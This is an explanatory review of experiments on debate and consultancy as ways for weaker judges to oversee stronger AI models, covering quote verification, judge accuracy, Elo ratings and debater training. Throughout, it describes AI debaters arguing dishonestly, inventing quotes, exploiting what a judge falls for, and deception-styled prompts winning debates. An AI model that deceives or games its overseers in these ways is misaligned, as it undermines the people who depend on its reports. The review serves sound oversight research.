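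Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses. Their honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and it wasn't always clear whether someone had lied. Judges still tended to vote against anyone caught in an obvious lie. But an unanswered claim is weaker evidence of truth than in the one-pixel game, because an honest debater may miss a false claim.

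### 84% against 74%

Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and in 74% of the consultancies. Michael and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, argued before human judges.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | 95% interval | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | 78–89% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
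| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 64–82% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 68–86% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 70–88% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The published text gives no numerical intervals, so those in the table come from applying a standard calculation, Wilson's method, to the counts and rounded percentages. A similar calculation gives a range of about zero to 21 points for the ten-point gap between human debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. A real benefit is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. A few different verdicts would have raised the p-value above the usual 5% threshold.

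The judges could not have reached 100%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as right. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the questions. Some judges did much better than others. The best two, both authors of the study, were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Choosing the best judges after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates their skill, but their accuracy does suggest that careful judges could do better than 84%.

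Dishonest human consultants won 40% of the time. If about half the consultants were honest, judges must have believed the honest ones nearly 90% of the time to average 74%. A dishonest consultant couldn't simply refuse to give evidence, because the judge knew which answer the consultant was defending and would have become suspicious. Consultants chose the quotes, but judges learned to ask for some from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned, or for one long passage from the beginning and another from the end. Even so, in the consultancies that judges got wrong, their most common difficulty was getting key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

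Debates took 68% as many rounds as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence. By the end, debaters had revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%. Debates reduced reading time by less than they reduced the number of rounds, because the two debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters a round, while a consultant wrote about 1,000. Based on the average number of rounds, a debate was about 89% as long as a consultancy, not counting what the judge wrote.

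Judges of consultancies were less accurate even though they saw more verified text. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges give little weight to a consultant's claims on their own, so consultants need many quotes, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it. The argument about the unused pixel is similar, except that here the opponent may miss things. Alternatively, quotes from two opposing sides may be more useful than a larger number chosen by one side.

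Debate looks worse by score than by accuracy. Anyone could get −1 by leaving both answers at 50%, and only judges of human debates did better than that on average. A judge with 84% accuracy who always claimed to be 84% sure would have scored about −0.75 after the usual number of rounds. The actual average was −0.89, mainly because the judges were too confident when they were wrong. When they were at least 95% sure in human debates, they were right only 88% of the time. Their final probabilities were off by an average of 11 points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies, so debate made them better calibrated, but they were still overconfident.

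### GPT-4 as a debater

With GPT-4 as the debater, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 quoted only 127 characters a round in debates, compared with 362 for people, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes. Judges also rated it much worse than people at answering its opponent.

The GPT-4 consultant was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it was dishonest and only 74% of the time when it was honest. They could recognize a dishonest consultant by its clumsy lies, but had no similar signal to confirm that a consultant was honest. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 may have lied poorly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest.

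They also see a trend in these results. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. If this continued, debate would become more valuable as AI systems got better at arguing. But neither change is statistically significant, nor is the difference between them, and people and GPT-4 differ in much more than skill at arguing. The trend is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study is too small to establish it. Khan and colleagues later provided better evidence for using models as debaters, with human judges reaching 88% accuracy on model-written debates.

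### Debates from February, consultancies from June

Michael and colleagues ran the four conditions over different periods. They collected human debates from February to August 2023, but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July. People joined and left over these months, so the mix of debaters and judges changed.

It's hard to tell which way this biased the comparison. By June, many participants had months of practice, which could have made them better judges of consultancies but also better liars as consultants. Feedback sessions started late in the project and mostly covered consultancy and GPT-4, because everyone already had a lot of experience with human debates. Participants had much less time to learn how to question a consultant, and judge accuracy in consultancy might have improved with more practice.

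Michael and colleagues checked whether differences between judges could explain the gap between human debate and consultancy. After they adjusted for who was judging, the gap remained just significant (p = 0.049). They didn't adjust for changes in who was debating or for improvement over time. The 154 debates also aren't fully independent, because many shared a story and some shared a question, although the choice of story or question didn't appear to affect the results much.

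### Why debate might have helped in 2023 and not in 2022

The 2022 and 2023 studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested what arguments added to the evidence by comparing judges who saw excerpts and arguments from both sides with judges who saw only the excerpts. Michael and colleagues compared debate between two opponents to advice from a single consultant, whose quotes all came from the same side. Both results could be true even if arguments are almost useless and all the benefit comes from seeing evidence chosen by both sides. In the 2022 study, excerpts chosen by writers on both sides had already helped judges.

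Michael and colleagues name three differences in design that may have made their debates more useful:

- Debaters never knew which round would be the last, so any lie might still face a reply. In 2022, they wrote one argument or one rebuttal and never had to defend it again.
- The judge could ask questions and point out what was still unclear.
- The judge couldn't see the story and had to rely on the debaters. In 2022, judges could search it themselves.

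Having the story available must have reduced the need for arguments. With 90 seconds and no help, the 2022 judges answered 62% to 70% of questions correctly, while judges in most of the 2023 debates started close to 50%. But the 2022 judges still had plenty of room to improve, and the excerpts did help them, so their high starting point doesn't fully explain why the arguments didn't help.

More turns alone probably don't explain the difference either. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the two-turn study. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result for trained language models, with judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. However, both experiments fixed the length in advance, so neither tested whether people are more truthful in an open-ended debate, where a liar has to worry about a further reply even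 if the debate ends before one comes.

Debaters in 2023 were mostly experienced competitors, while the earlier ones were freelance writers. The 2023 judges also took turns as debaters, so they had practice at both telling and spotting lies. The questions were harder in 2023, and the debaters had more space. Because these changes were made together with the three in the list, the two sets of results don't show which ones mattered.

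The favourable result may also depend on the material. Michael (2024) notes in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the human experiments covered only one domain. OpenAI had earlier run small experiments in which people debated tricky physics questions without quotes or other revealed evidence. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be a significant problem with stories. A disputed claim about a story often depends on a passage that a debater can quote, but there is no such passage for a mistake in a chain of physical reasoning.

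Researchers could separate the value of the speeches from the value of the evidence by showing only the verified quotes from finished debates to new judges who haven't read the story. Parrish and colleagues ran a version of this test, but their judges could see the story. Michael and colleagues hid the story but always showed the speeches.

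## Language models debating with a quote-checking tool

Khan and colleagues came close to running that test in 2024. Language models debated stories that the judge could not see, while a program checked their quotations. In one variant, the debaters could only quote, and a language model judge did better than when it also saw their arguments.

### What counts as a match

A debater puts each quotation between a pair of tags. When the speech is finished, a program converts the tagged words and the whole story to lower case, removes the punctuation from both, and searches the story for the words as an unbroken sequence. It labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. The program ignores anything outside the tags, including text in ordinary quotation marks, and the judge is instructed not to trust such text. People who judge on the experiment's website see verified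 quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow.

The invented line about the engineer, "Maro still had the wrench in his hand when the lights went out", shows what the rule allows.

| What the debater tags | Label |
|---|---|
| "MARO STILL HAD THE WRENCH, in his hand" | Verified |
| "Maro was still holding the wrench when the lights went out" | Unverified |
| "Maro still had the wrench … when the lights went out" | Unverified |
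| "still had the wrench" and "when the lights went out", tagged separately | Both verified |

A paraphrase fails the check even if it is fair. Two fragments joined by dots also fail, because the program strips out the dots, leaving "wrench" directly followed by "when", which never happens in the story. A debater can instead tag the fragments separately and write its own words between them.

The program only compares strings, although the debaters' instructions call it an "external fact checker". It ignores punctuation, so the question "Maro wrecked the ship?" matches the statement "Maro wrecked the ship." A debater could also take those four words from the sentence "Nobody believed that Maro wrecked the ship", because a quotation may begin anywhere. But an honest debater who gets one word wrong receives the same label as one who invents a whole scene.

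### Sixteen drafts of every speech

The questions come from QuALITY, as in the earlier experiments with people, but Khan and colleagues filtered them more strictly. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and found it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds answered it correctly. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

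A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each. A consultant gets 300 words a round, so debate and consultation are both limited to 900 words in total. Quotes have no separate limit, but the stories are about 5,000 words long, so even a debate made up entirely of quotes would leave more than four fifths of the story hidden.

Both debaters receive the same instructions, whichever answer they defend. They should explain the background in the first speech, attack the opponent's case in the second and answer criticism in the third. Each also has a private space for notes, where it plans its argument and picks out quotes.

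To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had the model write 16 drafts of each speech and kept the best one (best-of-16). The program first checked the quotes in every draft. A second model, without access to the story, then read each draft beside a dummy reply that only said the opponent was wrong. The draft that made this model most likely to pick the debater's answer went into the debate. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both chose the drafts and judged the debates, so the debater could test its drafts on its own judge, much as the players in the 2018 digit game could test pixels on the classifier.

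Model judges favour long arguments, so the program discards drafts outside 70 to 150 words where it can, and shortens overlong ones if too few are left. Model judges can also favour an answer because it comes first or second, so each one sees every transcript twice, once with the answers and debaters swapped, and its accuracy is averaged over the two. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes changed its verdict after a swap but was more than 98% confident both times.

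Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people for the human experiments. The recruits trained for a week on easy questions about magazine articles and were shown the right answers, then spent a week being tested on hard questions about stories without seeing the answers. The researchers kept 21 of them based on how often each person agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions, without considering how often they were right. The final test had 47 questions and produced 953 verdicts.

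### 76% with a model judge, 88% with people

| What the judge has | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% |

Some of the human figures come from other sets of questions. The 60% is for a separate batch of 24 questions. The 89% is from earlier readers who answered QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues selected clearer questions and expect people with the full story to do at least as well on them.

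Consultancy helped human judges a good deal but barely helped the model judge, which tended to accept whatever the consultant told it. Debate helped both, and for the model judge it closed about 60% of the gap between judging from the question alone and judging with the whole story. For human judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and less certain when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048).

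The judge's questions made no difference to human judges' accuracy in debate, and they made model judges slightly less accurate. This counts against Michael and colleagues' suggestion that judges' questions helped to make their debates useful, at least for debates between models. Their suggestion that it helped for debaters not to know which round was the last may still be right, because although these debates had a fixed length, debaters were told before every speech that more rounds would follow.

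Michael and colleagues had reached only 78% accuracy with GPT-4 as the debater. The 16 drafts don't seem to be the main reason for the improvement. Khan and colleagues ran several smaller trials with people before the final test. The first used a version of GPT-4 that wrote only one draft, and accuracy in debates with a fixed transcript was between 86% and 92% in every trial. Better instructions and clearer questions are more likely explanations, but nobody has tested them separately.

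The human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy fairly well. In debates with a fixed transcript, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Overall they were slightly underconfident, whereas the judges in the 2023 study had been overconfident. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, with confident verdicts weighted more heavily, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different transcript, so combining verdicts may have made up for weak debates as much as for careless judging.

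### Better without the arguments

To find out how much the quotes contribute, Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy with arguments only, with quotes only, and with both. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 argued and GPT-4-Turbo judged. In both protocols, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a debater or consultant arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest with quotes alone, clearly higher than with both.

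So on average, the arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one, even though the honest debater could use them to expose its opponent. Parrish and colleagues' 2022 experiment with excerpts had also suggested this. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a bare list of quotes unnatural to read.

Some of the gain may come from better or more plentiful evidence rather than from the absence of lies. A debater that can't explain its quotes will choose ones that are clear on their own, which wouldn't happen if the arguments were deleted from a finished debate. If the word limit stayed the same, the debater could also quote more of the story.

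The choice of judge also matters, and here the judge was the same model as the debaters and lacked only the story. It therefore had little need of their reasoning, but their lies could still mislead it. A weaker judge, or a question that requires combining several distant passages, might give a different result. Khan and colleagues didn't run the quotes-only version with people, but in a survey of their human judges partway through the study, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotes.

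### Six rounds were no better than one

Khan and colleagues extended their debates to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two, although accuracy should rise with more rounds if refutation helps the honest side. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, got significantly worse after the second round. The researchers used three rounds in their other experiments because this was the shortest debate in which a debater could be criticised and then reply.

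After one round, neither debater has replied to the other, and the judge has only two independent cases, each with its own quotes. So for these judges, the benefit of debate came almost entirely from hearing both sides' evidence. Debaters may still write more careful opening speeches when they expect a reply, but this experiment can't detect that effect because every debater expected one.

Accuracy under consultancy did improve with more rounds. As the judge asked more questions, it became less likely to accept the consultant's answer, whether right or wrong, but this prevented more mistakes than it caused.

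Khan and colleagues infer from the flat debate results that dishonest debaters become more persuasive as rounds continue. But the model that chooses among the 16 drafts rated the dishonest debater's drafts less convincing in later rounds and the honest debater's more convincing. The two results may be compatible, because this model compares each draft with a dummy reply, not with the real opponent's answer. The honest debaters also repeated quotes or chose weak ones in some later speeches, and better choices might have made the extra rounds useful.

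### A label that judges ignored

Labeling quotes as verified can protect a judge from invented quotes only if the judge takes the labels into account, and at first the model judges didn't. Khan and colleagues showed this by changing only the labels in finished debates on 150 questions. In some copies, they marked one debater's verified quotes as unverified, and in others they removed the labels. With the original instructions, the judges' accuracy hardly changed, whichever debater lost its labels.

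The researchers then rewrote the instructions to explain how the matching works and to tell the judge not to trust unverified quotes, repeating this just before the verdict. They also told the judge to consider, while reasoning, whether verified quotes support each argument. With the new instructions, accuracy rose when the dishonest debater lost its labels and fell when the honest one did, so the judge was using the labels. However, Khan and colleagues report that model judges still sometimes gave credit to unverified quotes.

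Accuracy fell because the judge was strict about unverified quotes. The honest debater's quotes were all real in that test, and the judge turned against it only because they were labeled unverified. An honest debater who carelessly dropped a word from a quotation would be penalized in the same way. This rarely mattered in the human experiment. When Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people had judged wrongly, they didn't attribute any of the errors to unverified quotes from the honest side.

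A program could delete unverified quotes before the judge reads the speech, which would make labels unnecessary, but the debater could still make the same invented claim without quotation marks. With either method, the judge has to understand that a claim about the story deserves little trust without a verified quote to support it.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues are best known for their finding that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of their debates equal to

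$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

Claude 2.1 with a single draft was assigned a rating of zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, averaged over three model judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them. Each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides, so neither gains from getting the easier answer. Calculating the ratings doesn't require knowing which answers are true, so a developer could train debaters to win on questions that nobody can answer.

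The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four models by varying the number of drafts or by having the debater revise its speech after reading a critique. Each debater played four opponents on 291 questions. Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to give every debater two further ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. The rating for right answers was higher, and the difference grew as the overall rating rose.

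This difference is what determines judge accuracy when a model debates a copy of itself. If E^C is its rating on the right side and E^I its rating on the wrong side, the formula becomes

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}.$$

The judge is right half the time when the honest and dishonest sides have equal ratings, and about 76% of the time when the honest side is rated 200 points higher. A model that gained 100 points on both sides would beat more opponents but leave judge accuracy unchanged, so persuasiveness improves accuracy only if it helps the honest side more. To confirm that it helped the honest side more, Khan and colleagues had each model debate itself on 400 other questions, and accuracy rose with the overall rating.

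Consultants showed the opposite pattern. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The judge is then correct in 80% of the first cases and 60% of the second, for an average of 70%. If better drafts raise the consultant's success to 90% and 60%, the judge's accuracy falls to 65%. In the experiment, choosing from more drafts did help consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training had already made them good at defending true answers, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones. The consultant in the image experiments also became more harmful as it got stronger.

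The debate result is limited evidence about persuasion itself. A debater's rating depended most on which model it used, so much of the trend comes from comparing more capable models with less capable ones. The better debaters also quoted more accurately. GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotes, while weaker models invented more of theirs, and a judge that checks labels will reward accurate quoting whatever else the debater does. When a model other than the judge chose among the debaters' drafts, the judge was less accurate and the trend was weaker.

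Models also often gave up when they had to defend the wrong answer, even when instructed not to. This makes a judge look better than it is, because a debate is easy to judge when one side admits it is wrong. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by using tempting wrong answers and rewriting the instructions. Any remaining concessions could have inflated the 76%, but they are unlikely to explain the upward trend, since the debaters that concede most should also have the lowest ratings.

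The trend is less clear with human judges. People were less accurate when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo debated than in any trial with GPT-4 models. These two did about equally well with people even though their Elo ratings were 139 points apart, which suggests that people and models find different things convincing. Among the GPT-4 models, choosing from 16 drafts was not obviously better than using a single draft, but each trial used different questions, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

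### Hidden stories after 2024

These experiments all took place between November 2023 and January 2024. The models are now old, and newer ones may not share their weaknesses. A current model might give a verified label proper weight without special instructions. It might also be much better at finding a misleading passage, or at telling a convincing lie about an authentic one. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the quote-checking experiment with a leading model from 2025 or 2026.

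Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test, in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They also had models debate the hard QuALITY questions before a judge who couldn't see the story, but the protocol they describe has no quote checker. Their models had 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems of the time. They improved the debaters' instructions rather than their speeches, starting with 35 sets of instructions in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, the sets competed in debates, the worse half dropped out, and a model wrote new variants of the rest.

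Elo again correlated with judge accuracy, at 0.89 for the smallest model on new questions. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the run had only 10 questions and the comparison covers all seven styles, including one that Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept bad at debating as a control. Bad debaters probably give a judge little useful information, so including them could produce much of the correlation. In the run they show in most detail, instructions based on rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but those based on deception overtook them in the last two. No program checked quotes in these debates, which gave debaters more freedom to invent evidence, and it would be useful to know whether deception would still have come out ahead if one had.

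Reedi and colleagues mainly compared instructions evolved to win debates with a second population that earned points when two debaters together led the judge to the right answer. With these models and small sets of questions, judges were at least as accurate on new questions when the instructions had been selected for winning, and the drop in accuracy from training questions to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller.

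*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses the labels for another purpose. Models debate whether an AI's response to a task contains an error, and support their claims with checked quotes from the task's requirements. This tests whether debaters can point to the right requirement, rather than whether they can inform a judge about a story the judge cannot see.

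Much of the newer work, including the experiments by Carro and colleagues, doesn't hide a text from the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that most of the good results for debate come from experiments that do hide one, and they test debate on expert-level questions instead. Experiments without a hidden text don't show how well a modern judge would handle verified quotes from a text it can't read.

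## Training the debaters, and removing the hidden text

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by picking the best of several drafts, which doesn't change the model that writes them. In the original proposal, agents train on the outcomes of their debates. A model that trains on thousands of debates in front of one judge has far more opportunity to learn what that judge falls for. Two projects have trained debaters on hidden stories with verified quotes. In both, the debaters learned to win more often, but only one found that this made the judge more accurate.

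### Rewarding a debater for winning

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2, then Anthropic's main language model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earned a high reward. The questions came from QuALITY, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's, because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. A program labelled quotes as verified or unverified, but debaters could quote as much as they wanted. Radhakrishnan would have added a limit if debaters had started copying whole stories, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant.

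The debaters' reward depended on the judge's scores, not on the truth. The judge, a language model, gave each option a raw score before choosing between them, and each debater's reward was its own option's score minus the other's. If the judge gave A 2.0 and B 0.5, the debater for A earned 1.5 and the debater for B lost 1.5. The judge, however, was trained on the answer key to predict the right answer from the two speeches, so it was a protocol-trained judge like some of those in the image experiments.

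On 500 questions kept out of training, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions as the regular judge but shown only the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67%. The speeches therefore added 5.9 points to the judge's accuracy at the start and 10.7 points at the end.

Most of this improvement seems to have come from training the judge. Each accuracy figure averages over debaters of all strengths, so the rise doesn't show that better debaters helped. When Radhakrishnan compared stronger debaters with weaker ones, judge accuracy showed no strong trend, perhaps because the models weren't capable enough yet. The experiment also can't show what the second debater added, because the baseline was the blind judge rather than a consultant.

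Training the judge requires known answers, so for later work Radhakrishnan proposed training it on many tasks that have them, freezing it, and then using it to judge debaters as they train on a new kind of task.

### A frozen judge and a debater that practises against itself

Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a frozen judge from the start in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debater was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human judges' verdicts from two earlier studies, one by Michael and colleagues and one by Khan and colleagues. It never trained on speeches by the debaters it would assess. Without the training on human verdicts, the judge was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants are right only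 half the time.

The debater first learned to imitate debates from the same two studies. It then practised against itself, with two speeches a side. At each of its turns, the program generated two versions of the speech and continued the debate from both, so every practice debate had four endings. The value of a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer over the endings that followed from it.

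Training then taught the model to prefer the more valuable speech of each pair. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by giving the model a target for how strongly to prefer one speech to another:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big).$$

Here r is the value of a speech, γ is a constant set to 7 for debate, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If one speech leads to an average confidence of 80% and the other to 60%, the model should prefer the first with 80% probability. If the figures are 62% and 60%, the target is only about 53%, so the model learns little from a difference that could easily be noise.

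After this practice, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only learned by imitation. When it debated a copy of itself on hard QuALITY questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the earlier version, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant the same way. It convinced the judge in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

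Practice also changed how the two models used quotes. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, although this change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first speech. To check whether the models had learned habits that worked only on their own judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Its verdicts on how well different versions of each model did correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

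These results suggest that unsupported claims work less well when a debater has an opponent, because the judge can compare them with a speech that gives evidence. But a debater that quotes almost twice as much also shows the judge more of the story. Arnesen and colleagues didn't hold the amount of quotation fixed, so some of the 4 points may come from the extra text.

### Most of the gain came without replies

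Ordinary consultancy differs from debate in several ways, so Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines to separate their effects. The table gives judge accuracy, averaged over models from different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
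| Debate | 77% |

Averaging helps when the true answer has a stronger case but the false one still sounds plausible. Suppose the judge gives the true answer 90% after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and gives the false answer 60% after hearing the consultant who argues for that one. The judge is wrong in the second consultation taken alone. But averaging the true answer's 90% and 40% gives it 65%, so the judge gets the question right.

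Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate therefore appear even when neither side has read the other's speech. The other two points may not come from rebuttals either, because the consultants had trained without an opponent and learned to use less evidence. The judge mainly benefited from seeing the best evidence for both answers, so it is unclear how much debate would help a judge who could already see everything.

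### Nine sets of questions, six with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program verified the passages they quoted. Five other sets covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the judge saw the same question as the debaters. The ninth set added an image that both the debaters and the judge could see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant throughout, and four models of different strengths served as judges. None of the models was trained for the task.

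Debate beat consultancy in all three groups, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference on the image questions is statistically significant. A harder test for debate is to beat a judge who answers alone. Kenton and colleagues plot their accuracies rather than listing them, so the table shows only how debate compared with the judge's unaided answers.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden | Nothing hidden, with image |
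|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate helped every judge except the weakest when the article was hidden, but clearly helped only one when nothing was hidden. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here, because both were weaker than the debaters but probably strong enough to follow their arguments. Debate could not give Gemini 1.5 Pro new information when nothing was hidden, because the debaters had no information that it lacked.

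Every judge, including the weakest, did best when it could read the article and answer without any debate. Debate over a hidden article gives the judge some of what it would have learned by reading. This is useful when the judge can't read the article, but the experiment showed no further benefit.

Two question sets come close to isolating the effect of hiding a text from the judge. Both use the same very difficult science questions, from a collection called GPQA, but in one set the debaters also receive an expert's explanation of the right answer and quote from it. However, this hidden text explicitly supports the honest debater's answer, so a judge could succeed by noticing which debater's quotes sound like the explanation.

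Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate, even though it had all the information. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

### Letting the agent choose its side

Kenton and colleagues also estimated what happens when the agent argues for the answer it believes. They looked at the consultations and debates in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. Gemini chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of image questions. These figures measure what the model knew. They don't show whether a protocol encourages honesty, because Gemini, unlike the consultant in the image experiments, didn't pick the answer that the judge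 would find most convincing.

A consultant arguing alone for a side it had chosen usually convinced the judge, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges accepted right answers a little less often and rejected wrong ones much more often. On questions with a hidden article, this made judges less accurate overall in debate than in consultancy.

Suppose the agent is right on 88 of 100 questions. A judge who always agrees with it also gets 88 right, but rewards all 12 mistakes. A judge who accepts 78 of the right answers and rejects 6 of the wrong ones gets only 84 right, but rewards only 6 mistakes. The second judge could be the better one to train against, because a model rewarded for its mistakes will keep making them. Overall accuracy can therefore favour consultancy just because the consultant is usually right.

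### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues let both agents choose their positions. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge sees the whole problem and the solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the same proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming-competition problems, whose solutions automatic tests can check, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

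They report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones, and each score reflects both missed cases and false alarms. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5%, because it scores zero on the incorrect ones.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
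|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The gains on the first, fourth and fifth rows are statistically significant, but the first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or to a grid the proposed rule didn't fit.

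A debater more capable than the judge was not enough by itself to produce a gain. In the two pairs that showed no gain, the critic was better than the judge at solving the problems but no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. These judges also checked for themselves less often when there was a critic. In samples of the judges' correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found signs of independent checking in 61% to 82% of those from consultancy, but in only 16% to 53% from debate. In the three successful pairs, judges checked in at least 78% of cases under every protocol.

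With only five pairs of models, this explanation is still a hypothesis. The three successful pairs were also the most capable ones, so general ability could explain much of the pattern. But the gains show that debate can help a judge even when nothing is hidden from the judge.

Here, too, the back-and-forth rarely changed the verdict. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate.

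### People and models judging little-known facts

Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them were likely to know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experiment had no hidden text and no way to verify a quote. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028), while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

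This is encouraging for debate, but the comparison with consultancy is weak. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. At those sizes, the final gap of nearly 9 points has a 95% interval from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The debate group also started below chance (50%), so some of its improvement could be a drift back towards that level. Two other groups, which read debates before discussing them, started close to 50% and rose to 63.0% and 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests.

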